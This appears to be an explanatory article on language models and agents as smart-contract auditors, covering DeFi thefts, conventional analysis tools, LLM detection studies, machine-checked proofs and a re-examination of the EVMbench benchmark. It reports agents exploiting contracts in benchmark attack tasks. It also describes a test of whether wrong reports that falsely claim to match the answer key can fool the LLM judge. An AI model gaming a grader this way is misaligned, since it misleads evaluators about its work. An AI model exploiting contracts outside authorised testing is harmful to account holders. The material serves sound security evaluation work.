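# Language Models as Auditors of Smart Contracts

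## Smart contracts, audits and how a reviewer is scored

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds money or other assets and moves them according to fixed rules. A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many independent computers, which all run the same transactions in the same order and get the same result. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that runs such programs, and several others copy its design. Developers usually write contracts in a language called Solidity, which a compiler turns into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network executes. Once deployed, a contract has a fixed address and its own balance. Anyone can call one of its functions by sending a transaction with the inputs and, in some cases, a payment. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* uses a comparison from Nick Szabo, who coined the term. He likened a smart contract to a vending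 machine, which dispenses a snack in return for the right money and selection, without a shopkeeper.

Contracts can call one another, so developers combine them into larger services. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is the usual name for exchanges, lending markets and similar services that run this way. They held about $148 billion in late May 2026, according to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026).

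### Why theft is quick and hard to undo

Contract code is usually public because users should not have to rely on anyone the way a bank's customers rely on the bank. For that, they or someone they listen to must be able to read the rules. *Verifying smart contracts*, another Ethereum guide, therefore requires that outsiders be able to check the published source against the program running at the address. A service does this by recompiling the source and comparing the result with the bytecode on the chain, but Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* warns that a contract can pass and still be unsafe. Some developers don't publish their source at all. In an Anthropic fellowship project, Xiao, Killian and colleagues filtered the tokens that developers had launched on Binance Smart Chain over six months of 2025. Of the 39,000 that people traded in September, 23,500 had published source.

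Withholding a contract's source code gives little protection, because anyone can decompile the bytecode on the chain. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from services whose contracts had no verified source code. Chainalysis links the rise in such thefts to language models that can read decompiled bytecode faster than any human team.

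An attacker who finds a flaw in a smart contract can steal money through an ordinary transaction. The network executes it without human review, and nobody can reverse it once the ledger has recorded it. Xiao and colleagues recount that in November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a currency exchange, and stole more than $120 million.

The developers often cannot repair the program either. Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security* describes two workarounds. Developers can put a fixed contract in front that forwards every call to a second contract, which they can later replace, or they can build in an emergency stop. However, an upgrade may need several parties' approval while a theft is under way, and an emergency stop requires users to trust whoever controls it, when the contract was supposed to remove the need for such trust. Some contracts have neither provision.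 White's *Assume it's cooked* describes how Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that the cryptography under Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, was no longer safe. Nobody could patch the contracts, which held about $491 million, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money over the following weeks. The weakness was in the underlying mathematics, not the contract code, but nobody could have patched a coding error either.

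All of this turns the checking of contracts into a contest with an opponent. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, made the point in the May 2026 post that The Block reported: the defenders have to fix every bug, and a thief needs one. A little arithmetic shows how steep the slope is. Suppose a contract has ten serious flaws and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the rest. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. So a reviewer who looks excellent by the share of flaws found still leaves an opening roughly two times in three. (Real flaws are not independent, and a thief may well overlook the same obscure ones that the reviewer did, which softens the figure somewhat.)

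In October 2025, AI agents run by Xiao and colleagues in a simulation found a previously unknown flaw in a live contract. The contract did not check who could collect certain fees. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer, and four days later someone else found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

Aráoz concluded that all of DeFi is now unsafe and advised friends and family to leave it. OpenZeppelin distanced itself and called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*. Other critics, such as Marc Zeller (cited in BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Security Expert Warns All DeFi Unsafe as AI Agents Outpace Auditors*), blame the recent losses on careless operations, not bugs. Zeller has a fair point. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* lists four incidents of more than $100 million in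 the first half of 2026, three of which came from deceiving people or from plain fraud. Even a perfect code auditor would probably not have prevented any of those three, which account for $717 million, about half of all the losses Beosin recorded.

Code auditors still have plenty to do. Beosin also counts 33 thefts from outdated tokens and contracts on a single chain, with losses ranging from $10,000 to several hundred thousand dollars each, and says that attackers use AI tools to scan old code in bulk. DL News describes a larger theft of $26 million from a service called Truebit, through a pricing flaw in code more than five years old. Researchers suspect that AI helped to find the flaw, but they have no proof. Even if people have looked at a contract for five years without finding a flaw, it stays exposed for as long as it holds money, and the cost of searching it keeps falling.

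### How people and tools check the code

An audit is a review of a defined body of code that aims to find all its serious flaws before money depends on it. Traditionally, a project hires a security firm, whose staff read the code and write a report. Trail of Bits, one of these firms, promises its clients a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding. Severity ranks a flaw, normally as critical, high, medium or low, by how much harm it could do and how easily. A flaw that lets any stranger empty the contract is critical, while one that costs a user a fraction of a cent in rare circumstances is low. A flaw can also do harm without theft. *Smart contract security* describes a fault in the Parity wallet that permanently locked up more than $300 million of Ethereum's currency. The same guide warns developers not to treat an audit as a guarantee, because auditors also miss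 flaws.

In a public audit contest, many researchers review the same code within a fixed period, and the organiser pays for confirmed flaws. The best-known platform, Code4rena, supplied the material for EVMbench, a widely used test of AI agents. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of serious flaws in a live system. One finder earned a large bounty for reporting a bug that would have let an attacker create unlimited currency on Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. *Smart contract security* suggests scaling the reward to the money at stake, because a small bounty gives the finder little reason to report a flaw instead of using it to steal from a contract that holds a lot of money.

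Software does part of the checking. A static analyser, such as Slither, searches the code for known flaw patterns without running it. Symbolic execution, the technique behind Mythril, follows the paths through a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs, then uses a solver to check whether any values could lead to a forbidden state. A fuzzer, such as Echidna, runs the contract repeatedly on random inputs and checks whether any of them break a rule. Formal verification, the most rigorous of these methods, requires a written specification of how the contract must behave. A tool such as Certora's prover then tries to prove mathematically that a model of the code meets the specification in every case. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, the code can pass and still contain flaws.

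Each of these tools needs someone to define in advance what counts as wrong, either as a pattern to look for or as a rule that must never break. A language model agent can start with less defined in advance. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a working loop, and chooses at each step what to read or run next. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) traced the actions of several agents during audits and found that they commonly read their instructions, explore the folders, open the project's description, analyse the code, search, trace and test, and then write a report.

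This differs from a static analyser mainly in the third step. An agent can read the documentation, comments and function names, infer what the contract is for, and compare that with what the code does. It can also use the older tools. Gao and colleagues collected 83 "skills", which are published packages of written instructions that help agents audit contracts. Of these, 19 rely on dedicated vulnerability-analysis tools, and 18 of those use Slither. However, an agent may produce a different list of warnings on a second run, whereas a static analyser always returns the same warnings for the same code. A clean report from an agent also does not rule out flaws that the agent did not consider.

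### Known patterns and faulty rules

Some flaws follow a recognisable pattern in the code, whatever the contract is for. The simplest is missing access control, where unauthorised callers can use a sensitive function. Reentrancy is subtler. A contract calls another contract before it has finished updating its own records, and the other contract can call back in while those records are out of date. In an overflow, a sum exceeds the largest number its storage can hold and wraps round to a small one.

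*Introduction to smart contracts* contains a toy contract for a cupcake machine that only its owner may refill. If the line that checks the caller were removed, anyone could raise the recorded stock without adding any cupcakes. A tool needs no information about the contract's purpose to catch this bug, because it only has to detect a function that changes stored data and contains no check on the caller.

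The machine might also have a refund rule that pays the current price for any unopened cupcake a customer returns. If cupcakes cost one coin on Monday and two on Tuesday, a customer can buy one on Monday, return it on Tuesday and gain a coin. The access checks and arithmetic are correct, and the program does what its designer intended, but the design is wrong because a refund should return the price paid. Auditors call this a flaw in business logic. A search for patterns won't find it, because every shop looks up prices and then makes payments. A prover would catch it if somebody had specified that no customer may take out more than they put in, but a designer who had thought of that would probably not have written the refund rule.

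*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that conventional tools handle well-defined classes of flaw but cannot reason about logic specific to one application. Much of the interest in language models comes from the hope that they can. In practice, the two categories overlap. Balancer's bug was a rounding error, which is a familiar kind of mistake, but whether a particular amount should round up or down depends on who gains from the difference. That depends on how the exchange's business works, which no general pattern can capture.

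### Recall, precision and the unmatched report

Researchers score a reviewer, human or machine, against a ground truth, which is the list of flaws accepted as real in the code under review. They usually compile this list from an earlier audit or contest, or from actual thefts. A grader, often a language model, then decides which of the reviewer's reports describe a flaw on the list.

Take an invented case. The ground truth holds 20 flaws. The reviewer submits 30 reports, and 10 of them match, each a different flaw.

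Recall = flaws found ÷ flaws on the list = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%

Precision = matching reports ÷ all reports = 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

Low recall leaves flaws in the code, and low precision means that somebody spends days reading reports that lead nowhere. Neither measure is much use alone. If a contract has 20 flaws, a reviewer who submits only one correct report has 100% precision but 5% recall, while one who flags every line may reach high recall but leave the client with too many false reports to check. Peng and colleagues point out that a test which counts only recall rewards over-reporting. In their example, an agent with 20 findings, of which 3 are real, makes more work than it saves. Gao and colleagues report both recall and precision, under the names "detect score" and "disclosure precision". They also add up the prize money that the original contest attached to each flaw found. This gives a rough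 measure of severity, which a plain count ignores.

The other 20 reports matched nothing on the list, but that does not establish that they are false alarms (reports of flaws that are not real). The list contains only flaws that earlier reviewers noticed or thieves used. Peng and colleagues built one of their test sets from 22 real attacks, with exactly one listed flaw for each, so an agent that found a second, genuine flaw in one of those contracts would get no credit for it. They acknowledge the same limit for lists drawn from human audits, where the grader cannot credit a valid finding that the auditors missed. Other unmatched reports may be correct but too minor for the list, or may describe a listed flaw too loosely for the grader to accept the match.

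The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose experts check the 20 unmatched reports and confirm that 5 describe real flaws. The list grows to 25 flaws and the matches to 15, so precision rises from 33% to 50% and recall from 50% to 60%, although the reviewer's reports haven't changed. Recall against all the flaws in the code is at most 60%, because the reviewer also missed any flaw that is still undiscovered.

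Researchers can settle some disputed reports without a list of known flaws by copying the state of a blockchain onto an isolated machine and testing whether exploiting the flaw makes money there. This works because every computer on the network gets the same result from the same starting point. Xiao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it raised the agent's balance in such a copy by at least 0.1 units of the chain's own currency. Passing this test proves that a flaw is real, but a real flaw can still fail it, because a fault that locks money away forever earns an attacker nothing, and an agent can correctly describe a weakness that it lacks the skill to exploit.

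## Conventional tools, language models and the two together

Conventional tools catch few of the flaws behind large thefts. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) collected 127 attacks on DeFi services, which had cost $2.3 billion in total, and ran five tools on the robbed contracts. They chose the tools from a list of 75, mainly because they were still maintained, ran without human input and had many users. The five were Slither, Mythril, the fuzzer ConFuzzius, the older symbolic executor Oyente and the linter Solhint, which looks for style problems and simple mistakes. Each tool had up to an hour per contract.

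At least one tool flagged the exploited flaw in 11 of the 127 attacks, about 9%. Slither found all 11, Mythril found one of them, and the other three tools found none. All 11 were reentrancy flaws, so Slither found the flaw in 11 of the sample's 13 reentrancy attacks and in none of the other 114 attacks.

For 95 of the attacks, none of the five tools has a rule for the kind of flaw involved. These include the two most common causes: a missing check or piece of logic (42 attacks) and the manipulation of a price that the contract reads from the blockchain (29). At least one tool covers the general type of flaw in the other 32 attacks, but the tools still missed 21 of them. The tools therefore cover 25% of the attacks and detected about a third of those. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites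 this study as evidence that tools detect 25% of such flaws.

Slither produced 69 other reentrancy reports, which Chaliasos and colleagues did not check individually. If all 69 were false, Slither's precision on reentrancy would be 11 out of 80, or 14%. Chaliasos and colleagues argue that most must be false or harmless, because the contracts held millions of dollars and thieves would have used a real flaw. That argument is weak, because every contract in the sample contained a real flaw that nobody had used until the day of the theft.

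The researchers also estimate that tools which test a rule written by a person, such as Echidna or a prover, could have stopped 47 of the attacks. They did not run those tools, and the estimate assumes that somebody would have thought of the right rule. Of the 22 auditors who answered a survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, about three quarters spent no more than a fifth of their audit time on tools of any kind, and 38% did not find them useful.

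Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, reached a similar result mainly by reading about tools instead of running them. They gathered 462 high-severity bugs from 113 Code4rena contests and 54 bugs from reports of attacks and bug bounties, then kept those that an outside user could exploit, which left 341 and 44. They used the literature on 37 tools to list 17 types of bug that tools can detect. The list did not cover 271 of the contest bugs or 35 of the others, which is 79.5% of each group. This method tends to overstate what the tools can find, since a tool can miss a bug of a type that it covers.

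One of their examples is a bug in a contract called Redacted Cartel that several rounds of auditing, including automatic analysis, failed to catch. A token contract keeps a table of how much each owner allows each other person to spend. When somebody spends part of an allowance, the contract should reduce that person's entry, but one line in Redacted Cartel calculated the new figure from a different person's entry. The line looks correct to a reader who doesn't know what an allowance is for. The hacker who eventually reported the bug earned $560,000.

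Researchers have tried to write general rules that would catch such errors. The tool Vultron checks that the total of everyone's balances in an asset stays constant, but a lending service breaks that rule in normal operation. Zhang and colleagues judge that about 40% of the bugs that existing tools can't find are each specific to one project, so no general rule could find them. They think the rest have symptoms clear enough for future tools to look for.

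Both samples are somewhat unfair to conventional tools. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) explains that contest prizes push researchers to look beyond bugs that a machine can easily detect. A team that runs Slither before launch can also fix the flaws it finds, which then never appear in a record of thefts. The low scores therefore reflect the bugs left after people have used the tools, and are little evidence of how many thefts the tools have prevented.

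### Language models on the same code

The first tests of language models as auditors date from 2023. David and colleagues gave GPT-4 and an early version of Claude the code of 52 DeFi services that attackers had already robbed. Each prompt named one type of flaw and asked whether the contract had it. The models identified the right type in 40% of cases. Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT on nine types of flaw and found high recall but low precision. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise both studies in *Logic Meets Magic* and point out that the contracts in Chen's test set average only 23 lines.

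David's 40% can't be fairly compared with the 9% for conventional tools without testing both on the same code and counting false alarms, because a model that answers yes to most questions will score well on contracts that all have a flaw. Ince, Yu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Generative Large Language Model usage in Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*. They found 22 papers on the subject but could get only five of the systems running, including David's prompts. They ran these five, along with Slither and Mythril, on 609 flawed contracts. They then ran two of the systems again with a prompt that listed the flaws to look for.

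The table gives recall, then precision, for seven types of flaw. For each type, it shows the model-based system with the highest F1 score, which combines the two measures and is high only when both are high.

| Type of flaw | Best model-based system | Slither | Mythril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe delegation (running another contract's code on one's own records) | GPTLens, with list: 78% / 90% | 37% / 100% | 23% / 100% |
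| Dependence on transaction order | Detect Llama: 87% / 58% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 20% |
| Overflow | LLM-SmartAudit: 90% / 36% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 19% |
| Dependence on the clock | David's prompts: 95% / 65% | 83% / 74% | 87% / 85% |
| Checking who began a chain of calls instead of who made the last one | GPTLens: 40% / 55% | 69% / 82% | 85% / 10% |
| Reentrancy | GPTLens: 100% / 20% | 86% / 55% | 93% / 43% |
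| Ignoring a failed call | Detect Llama: 12% / 60% | 43% / 86% | 50% / 82% |

The models did better on the first two types and the conventional tools on the last three. Overflow is less clear, because it is listed as a win for the models in the paper's analysis but the results are described as mixed in its conclusion. The table also makes the models look better than they are, because the wins are spread across four systems and a user would have to know in advance which one to trust for which flaw. David's prompts caught every reentrancy flaw, but five out of six of their reentrancy reports were false.

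A system called FTAudit shows how little recall can mean. When Ince and colleagues added the list of flaws to its prompt, it reported nearly all of them in nearly every contract. Its recall rose to between 93% and 100% for seven of the eight types in the test, and its precision for those seven was between roughly zero and 27%. (The eighth type, funds that nobody can withdraw, is missing from the table because only Slither had a usable score.)

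Ince and colleagues concluded that none of the model-based systems could replace Slither or Mythril, though some were worth adding to an audit. Slither took about half a second per contract, the model-based systems took between 3 seconds and 2 minutes, and Mythril took about 7 minutes.

However, every flaw in this test belongs to a known pattern, which is where conventional tools should be strongest. By contrast, in *FTSmartAudit* (2024), which introduced the FTAudit models, Slither and Mythril found none of 376 bugs from audit contests. A small language model fine-tuned on contract flaws found 80 of the 128 bugs that the researchers classed as detectable by machine, and 28 of the 248 classed as undetectable. The model may have memorised some of these bugs, since Ince and colleagues list a collection of contest bugs among FTAudit's training material. Even so, finding 11% of the "undetectable"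 bugs is a poor result for a method whose main attraction was that it might understand what a contract is for.

### When a safeguard hides the flaw

Most early tests used contracts written in Solidity 0.4, an old version. Since version 0.8, the compiler has inserted overflow checks that stop a transaction when a sum grows too large. The review *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024) notes that 0.8 is the most used version in real applications but is rare in tests of tools.

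Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested five models on newer code. They first took about 1,000 files from well-known, well-audited projects, which they assumed to be free of serious flaws, and asked each model whether the contract was vulnerable to any attack. The models wrongly flagged between 45% and 85% of the files as vulnerable.

Next they tested the models on contest bugs, mostly in Solidity 0.8, and asked about one named type of flaw at a time. False alarms fell sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate in the first test, the rate dropped from 85% to between 7% and 36%, depending on the flaw. These figures overstate the improvement, because an auditor who wants to check for all six types has to ask six questions. GPT-4o-mini's six rates add up to about three false alarms for every four clean contracts, which is not far from its rate in the first test.

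Recall also fell, in some cases almost to zero. The 13% that the paper's abstract highlights is for GPT-4o-mini alone, which found 2 of 15 reentrancy flaws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 3, Yi-large and Qwen-plus found none, and Gemini 1.5 Pro found 14 but falsely flagged 38% of the clean contracts.

The researchers asked the models to explain each "no" answer. On arithmetic, the models cited the compiler's overflow checks. Those checks prevent overflow, but the question also covered wrong calculations, which no compiler can detect. On reentrancy, the models cited protective code from a well-known library, but a contract can use such code incorrectly or still be vulnerable elsewhere. In both cases, the models seem to have stopped looking for flaws once they recognised a safeguard.

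The researchers then put the same questions to the same models about 48 contracts in Solidity 0.4, where such safeguards are rare. GPT-4o-mini now found 11 of 12 reentrancy flaws. This fits the explanation, but the old contracts came from a different collection with different kinds of bug. More importantly, GPT-4o-mini also raised many false alarms on the old code, flagging 69% of the clean contracts along with 92% of the flawed ones. On the new code it flagged 8% of the clean contracts and 13% of the flawed ones. It distinguished the two poorly in both cases, and the difference was mostly in how readily it flagged contracts. A test that reported only recall would therefore have made the model look excellent on old code and useless on new code.

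These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Any newer model is still worth checking for the error of treating a familiar safeguard as sufficient, since human auditors can make it too.

### Two ways to miss a flaw

A static analyser applies the same rules on every run, so it will miss a flaw for which it has no rule in every contract it checks. This is a serious limit, but people can find out which flaws a tool will miss. Chaliasos and colleagues, for example, could list the types of flaw each tool covers before they ran anything. A fixed rule also raises the same false alarm wherever harmless code fits the pattern.

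A language model has no such list. It can work out what a contract is for, which was necessary to find the Redacted Cartel bug, but it picks each word of its answer partly at random, so its findings vary. Hu and colleagues name inconsistent findings from repeated runs as one of the main drawbacks of giving contracts directly to a model. Their own system was more consistent, with nearly the same serious findings across three runs per model, but that test covered only one project.

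Running a model several times helps when it misses a flaw at random, but not when it misses the flaw for the same reason each time. If the model notices a flaw in half of its runs, at random, at least one of three runs will catch it seven times out of eight. If the model dismisses the flaw because it sees a trusted library, it will probably do so in all three runs, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the flaw isn't there.

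Conventional tools and language models miss different vulnerabilities, so running both should find more than either alone. But it also produces both sets of false alarms, so most researchers who combine them give each a separate job.

Hu and colleagues built Heimdallr, which works this way. Slither first maps which functions call each other or share data, and Heimdallr uses the map to divide the code into groups of related functions. A language model reads each group and suggests flaws. For sensitive arithmetic, the model translates the code into equations, and a solver searches for values that would cause a problem. The model then reviews the suggestions and discards duplicates, cases that a safeguard elsewhere prevents, and attacks that depend on unrealistic conditions, such as a stolen key.

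Heimdallr reached an F1 score of 0.62 on real code. Hu and colleagues ran three earlier model-based tools on 80 real projects, and each either found almost nothing or raised false alarms more than 97% of the time. When a group of contracts is too long for the model, Heimdallr removes standard library code, on the assumption that the model already knows it. This looks risky in light of the Solidity 0.8 results, and it would make a flaw in how a contract uses its library harder to see.

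Ince and colleagues consider another division of labour among the most promising. In LLM4Fuzz, a language model flags the parts of a contract that look complex or suspicious, and a fuzzer tests those parts first. A wrong flag wastes some computing time, but it can't create a false alarm on its own, because the fuzzer still has to find an input that breaks a rule.

### The Miden audit

In 2026 Trail of Bits used language models more ambitiously, to build new conventional tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the firm's review of the Miden virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and produces a short mathematical proof that it ran them correctly. Other people can then check the result without repeating the work. The review covered Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic procedures that other software relies on. The library is not an ordinary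 smart contract, but mistakes in it could also cost account holders their money.

The library was written in Miden's own assembly language, which the auditors had never seen. Its instructions don't name their inputs but take them from the top of a stack and put the result back there, so a reader has to keep track of the whole stack in their head. Hardly any software existed to help. The code was also unfinished, which gave the auditors six months to prepare.

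They had agents build the missing tools. Within a few days, Claude had a working prototype of an editor extension that let the auditors jump between procedures and see what each instruction does to the stack. A decompiler, which turns the assembly code into something closer to ordinary code, took several months and more than 100 AI-written changes. The agents also built a static analysis engine and a formal model of the machine in Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs that a computer can check.

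The decompiler was hard to build because many procedures don't declare how many values they take or return, and different branches of the same procedure can leave the stack at different heights. The auditors chose to support only part of the language and decompile that part correctly. One model, Claude, wrote the code and another, Codex, reviewed it. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random set of procedures and compared the results with the originals. Every error they found became a permanent test.

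The tools exposed security flaws. In the worst one that Dahlgren names, the library accepted a value from the party running the program without checking it, so a dishonest party could have forged signatures and stolen from account holders. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that procedures behave correctly, which cover a large part of the library.

This is the firm's own account of its work, and it includes no comparison with a team that had six months and no agents. The approach does offer a way around unstable answers. A model may write a different analyser each time someone asks for one, but once the auditors have tested and kept an analyser, it applies the same rules to every procedure. Agents also reduced the work of building the analyser enough to make it practical for a language that only one project uses.

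### Why a checked proof needs less trust

The 95 proofs deserve more confidence than the same models' opinions would, because Lean checks them. Somebody first writes a precise statement, for example that a procedure returns the right answer for every possible input, and a model then writes a proof. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel rejects it, the model has to try again. The check doesn't depend on how often the model failed or whether it understood what it was doing.

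A written audit report offers no such protection. A person has to check each flaw it lists, and the report gives no way to confirm that the rest of the code has none. The decompiler falls somewhere in between, because the auditors tested it on many examples, but a mistake in an untested case could still mislead a reader of its output.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, far more than anyone could read, but people have to trust only the specifications and definitions, which run to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of that total. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs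 that had gone unnoticed for years.

Formal verification can still fail because of a wrong or incomplete specification, even when proofs take less work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that once AI does much of the proof work, the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model of the code. People also have to read the statements carefully. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct found that a full cryptographic protocol can require a thousand lines of statements, though checking them was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

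The checking software can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Anyone who looked only at the check marks on the screen would have believed the proof. The cause was a bug in how Lean handles text, not in the kernel's logic, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

Proofs also often cover only part of a system. In October 2025, two companies announced that they would verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, another virtual machine of Miden's type. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes the outcome more narrowly, as strong security properties for certain parts.

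Code also changes after people have checked it. Starknet, a network that settles transactions on Ethereum, had been through a professional audit, and its developers had formal proofs for some of the circuits in its proof system. In June 2026 a rewrite of existing code still introduced a critical flaw. An AI auditor run by the company Axiom found the flaw, and Axiom reported it on 5 June, within days of the change.

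## EVMbench and what its re-examination found

Researchers can measure how much an AI auditor misses only by testing it on code with known flaws. EVMbench, probably the best-known test of this kind for agents, came out in February 2026. OpenAI built it with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, using 120 high-severity flaws from 40 repositories, mostly from Code4rena contests.

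### How the benchmark works

The agent gets one repository in an isolated container with no internet access, so it can't look up the old audit. It reads the code and writes a report. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then compares the description of each listed flaw with the report and decides whether the report identifies it. The score is recall, the share of the 120 flaws that GPT-5 marks as identified, so false alarms don't lower it.

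EVMbench also has a repair task, in which the agent must fix the code without breaking it, and an attack task, in which it must take the money from contracts on a private test blockchain. The developers ran 14 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and settings. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports the best results. Claude Opus 4.6 found 45.6% of the flaws, while GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5% and carried out 72% of the attacks.

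EVMbench's developers concluded that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when the developers told it which mechanism was broken. Hints of the same kind raised its attack score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and more detailed hints raised it to 95.8%. Peng and colleagues accept the conclusion for repairs but not for attacks, because none of the agents they tested could reproduce any of 22 real thefts.

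### Twenty-six configurations instead of fourteen

The original test mostly ran each model in its own company's harness, so nobody could tell how much of a score was due to the model rather than the harness. Peng and colleagues repeated the detection task in late February and early March 2026 with 26 configurations, covering four model families and three harnesses (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode).

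Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code came first again, finding 57 of the 120 flaws, or 47.5%. Its original score was 45.6%, so the gain is only about two flaws. It found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 repositories, but averaged only 1.9 in those 30, while the average repository has three. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that agents in the original test sometimes stopped after finding one flaw instead of searching the rest of the code, which may partly explain the low average.

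The ranking below the top is much less certain. Nineteen of the 26 configurations found between 26 and 35 flaws, and most configurations ran only once, so a little luck could move an agent up or down many places. Luck is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.6's lead of 12 flaws over the next agent, or for the gap between Gemini 3 Pro, which came last with 20 flaws, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 42. The original test had included only the older Gemini model, which made Google's models look weaker than they were by then.

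Rankings also changed from task to task. Gemini 3 Pro was last at finding flaws but tied for fourth at exploiting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on EVMbench and last of eight on the 22 real thefts.

A bigger discrepancy concerns OpenAI's models, and Peng and colleagues don't discuss it. In the re-run, GPT-5.3-Codex found between 22% and 29% of the flaws, depending on the settings. *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench*, which compares Dria's agent with the EVMbench leaderboard, implies a score of about 39% for the same model. For GPT-5.2, the re-run gives 24% to 28%, while *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), from the blockchain company Nethermind, gives 38%. These gaps of roughly ten points between tests of nominally the same model on the same flaws are larger than any harness effect in the re-run.

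One possible cause is that Peng and colleagues accessed every model through OpenRouter, an intermediary service. They acknowledge research showing that some such services deliver a different model from the one they advertise, but they have no evidence that OpenRouter did.

### Harness and reasoning effort

The re-run allows six comparisons, each of one model in two harnesses. Four of them use GPT-5.3-Codex at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model may generate before it answers. The table gives the number of flaws found, out of 120.

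| Model | Its own company's harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, very high | 30 | 28 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to six flaws, or 5 percentage points. Peng and colleagues find this surprising, because their version of OpenCode was older than either rival. The evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenCode would still do better in at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time if the harness made no difference. But Opus 4.5 ran out of time on five repositories in OpenCode and on two in Claude Code, so its gain from OpenCode may be larger than the table shows.

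Gao and colleagues later ran a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same three harnesses. It found 32 flaws with one harness and 34 with each of the other two. So the choice between general-purpose harnesses probably matters a little, but much less than the choice of model.

A pipeline built specially for auditing can matter far more. In *Shuttle*, Xue, She and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the sequence of steps around it. On 13 projects they had not used to develop the pipeline, average recall rose from 28.6% with a simple three-step version to 70.3% with the final one. The researchers were testing their own system, and several of them work at the security firm CertiK.

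More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 found 29 flaws at low effort, 31 at medium, and 34 at both high and very high. GPT-5.3-Codex did best at low effort in both harnesses, as the table shows. However, when it could divide the work among several copies of itself, it did best at very high effort, finding 31 flaws.

The most striking reversal was in the attack task, where GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at low effort and 29.2% at very high effort. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks. But it scored 16.7% at medium effort and 23.6% at high effort, so its scores rose with effort after the first drop. With only 24 flaws in the task and one run per setting, chance explains this pattern at least as well as overthinking does. Users can't assume that paying for more reasoning will uncover more flaws, but they also have little reason to think that more reasoning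 does harm.

### How accurate is the judge?

Every detection score depends on a language model's judgment of whether a report matches a listed flaw. Peng and colleagues tested this judge by having GPT-5 rewrite the true descriptions of the flaws. The judge should accept versions with small changes that still identified the right flaw, and reject those with changes serious enough that they no longer did. A third set consisted of wrong reports that opened by claiming to match the official answer, to test whether an agent could raise its score with such a claim.

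The researchers used GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to judge these reports. All three accepted every one of the 120 correct reports. GPT-5 also accepted 3 of the 120 wrong reports and 4 of the 120 that opened with a false claim, while the two newer models each accepted one of each kind. The wrong report that all three accepted seems to have been a bad test case because it was still too close to the real flaw.

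The 99.2% accuracy that the paper highlights is for the newer judges. GPT-5, which graded the actual results, rejected 97.5% of the plain wrong reports. At that rate, it would credit a typical agent with about two extra flaws, too few to change the overall findings.

This test leaves out the harder cases because its reports were designed to be clearly right or clearly wrong. Real reports often name the right function but the wrong cause, or describe a problem so loosely that two experts could disagree about whether it matches. A judge could therefore do very well on the test and still be too generous or too strict with vague reports.

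Xue and colleagues checked the judge in their own study more realistically, by having a different kind of model review 60 of the judge's actual verdicts. The two models agreed on 58. Both could be lenient in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that an expert would agree. Xue and colleagues leave a larger check by human experts to future work.

### A faulty component declared secure
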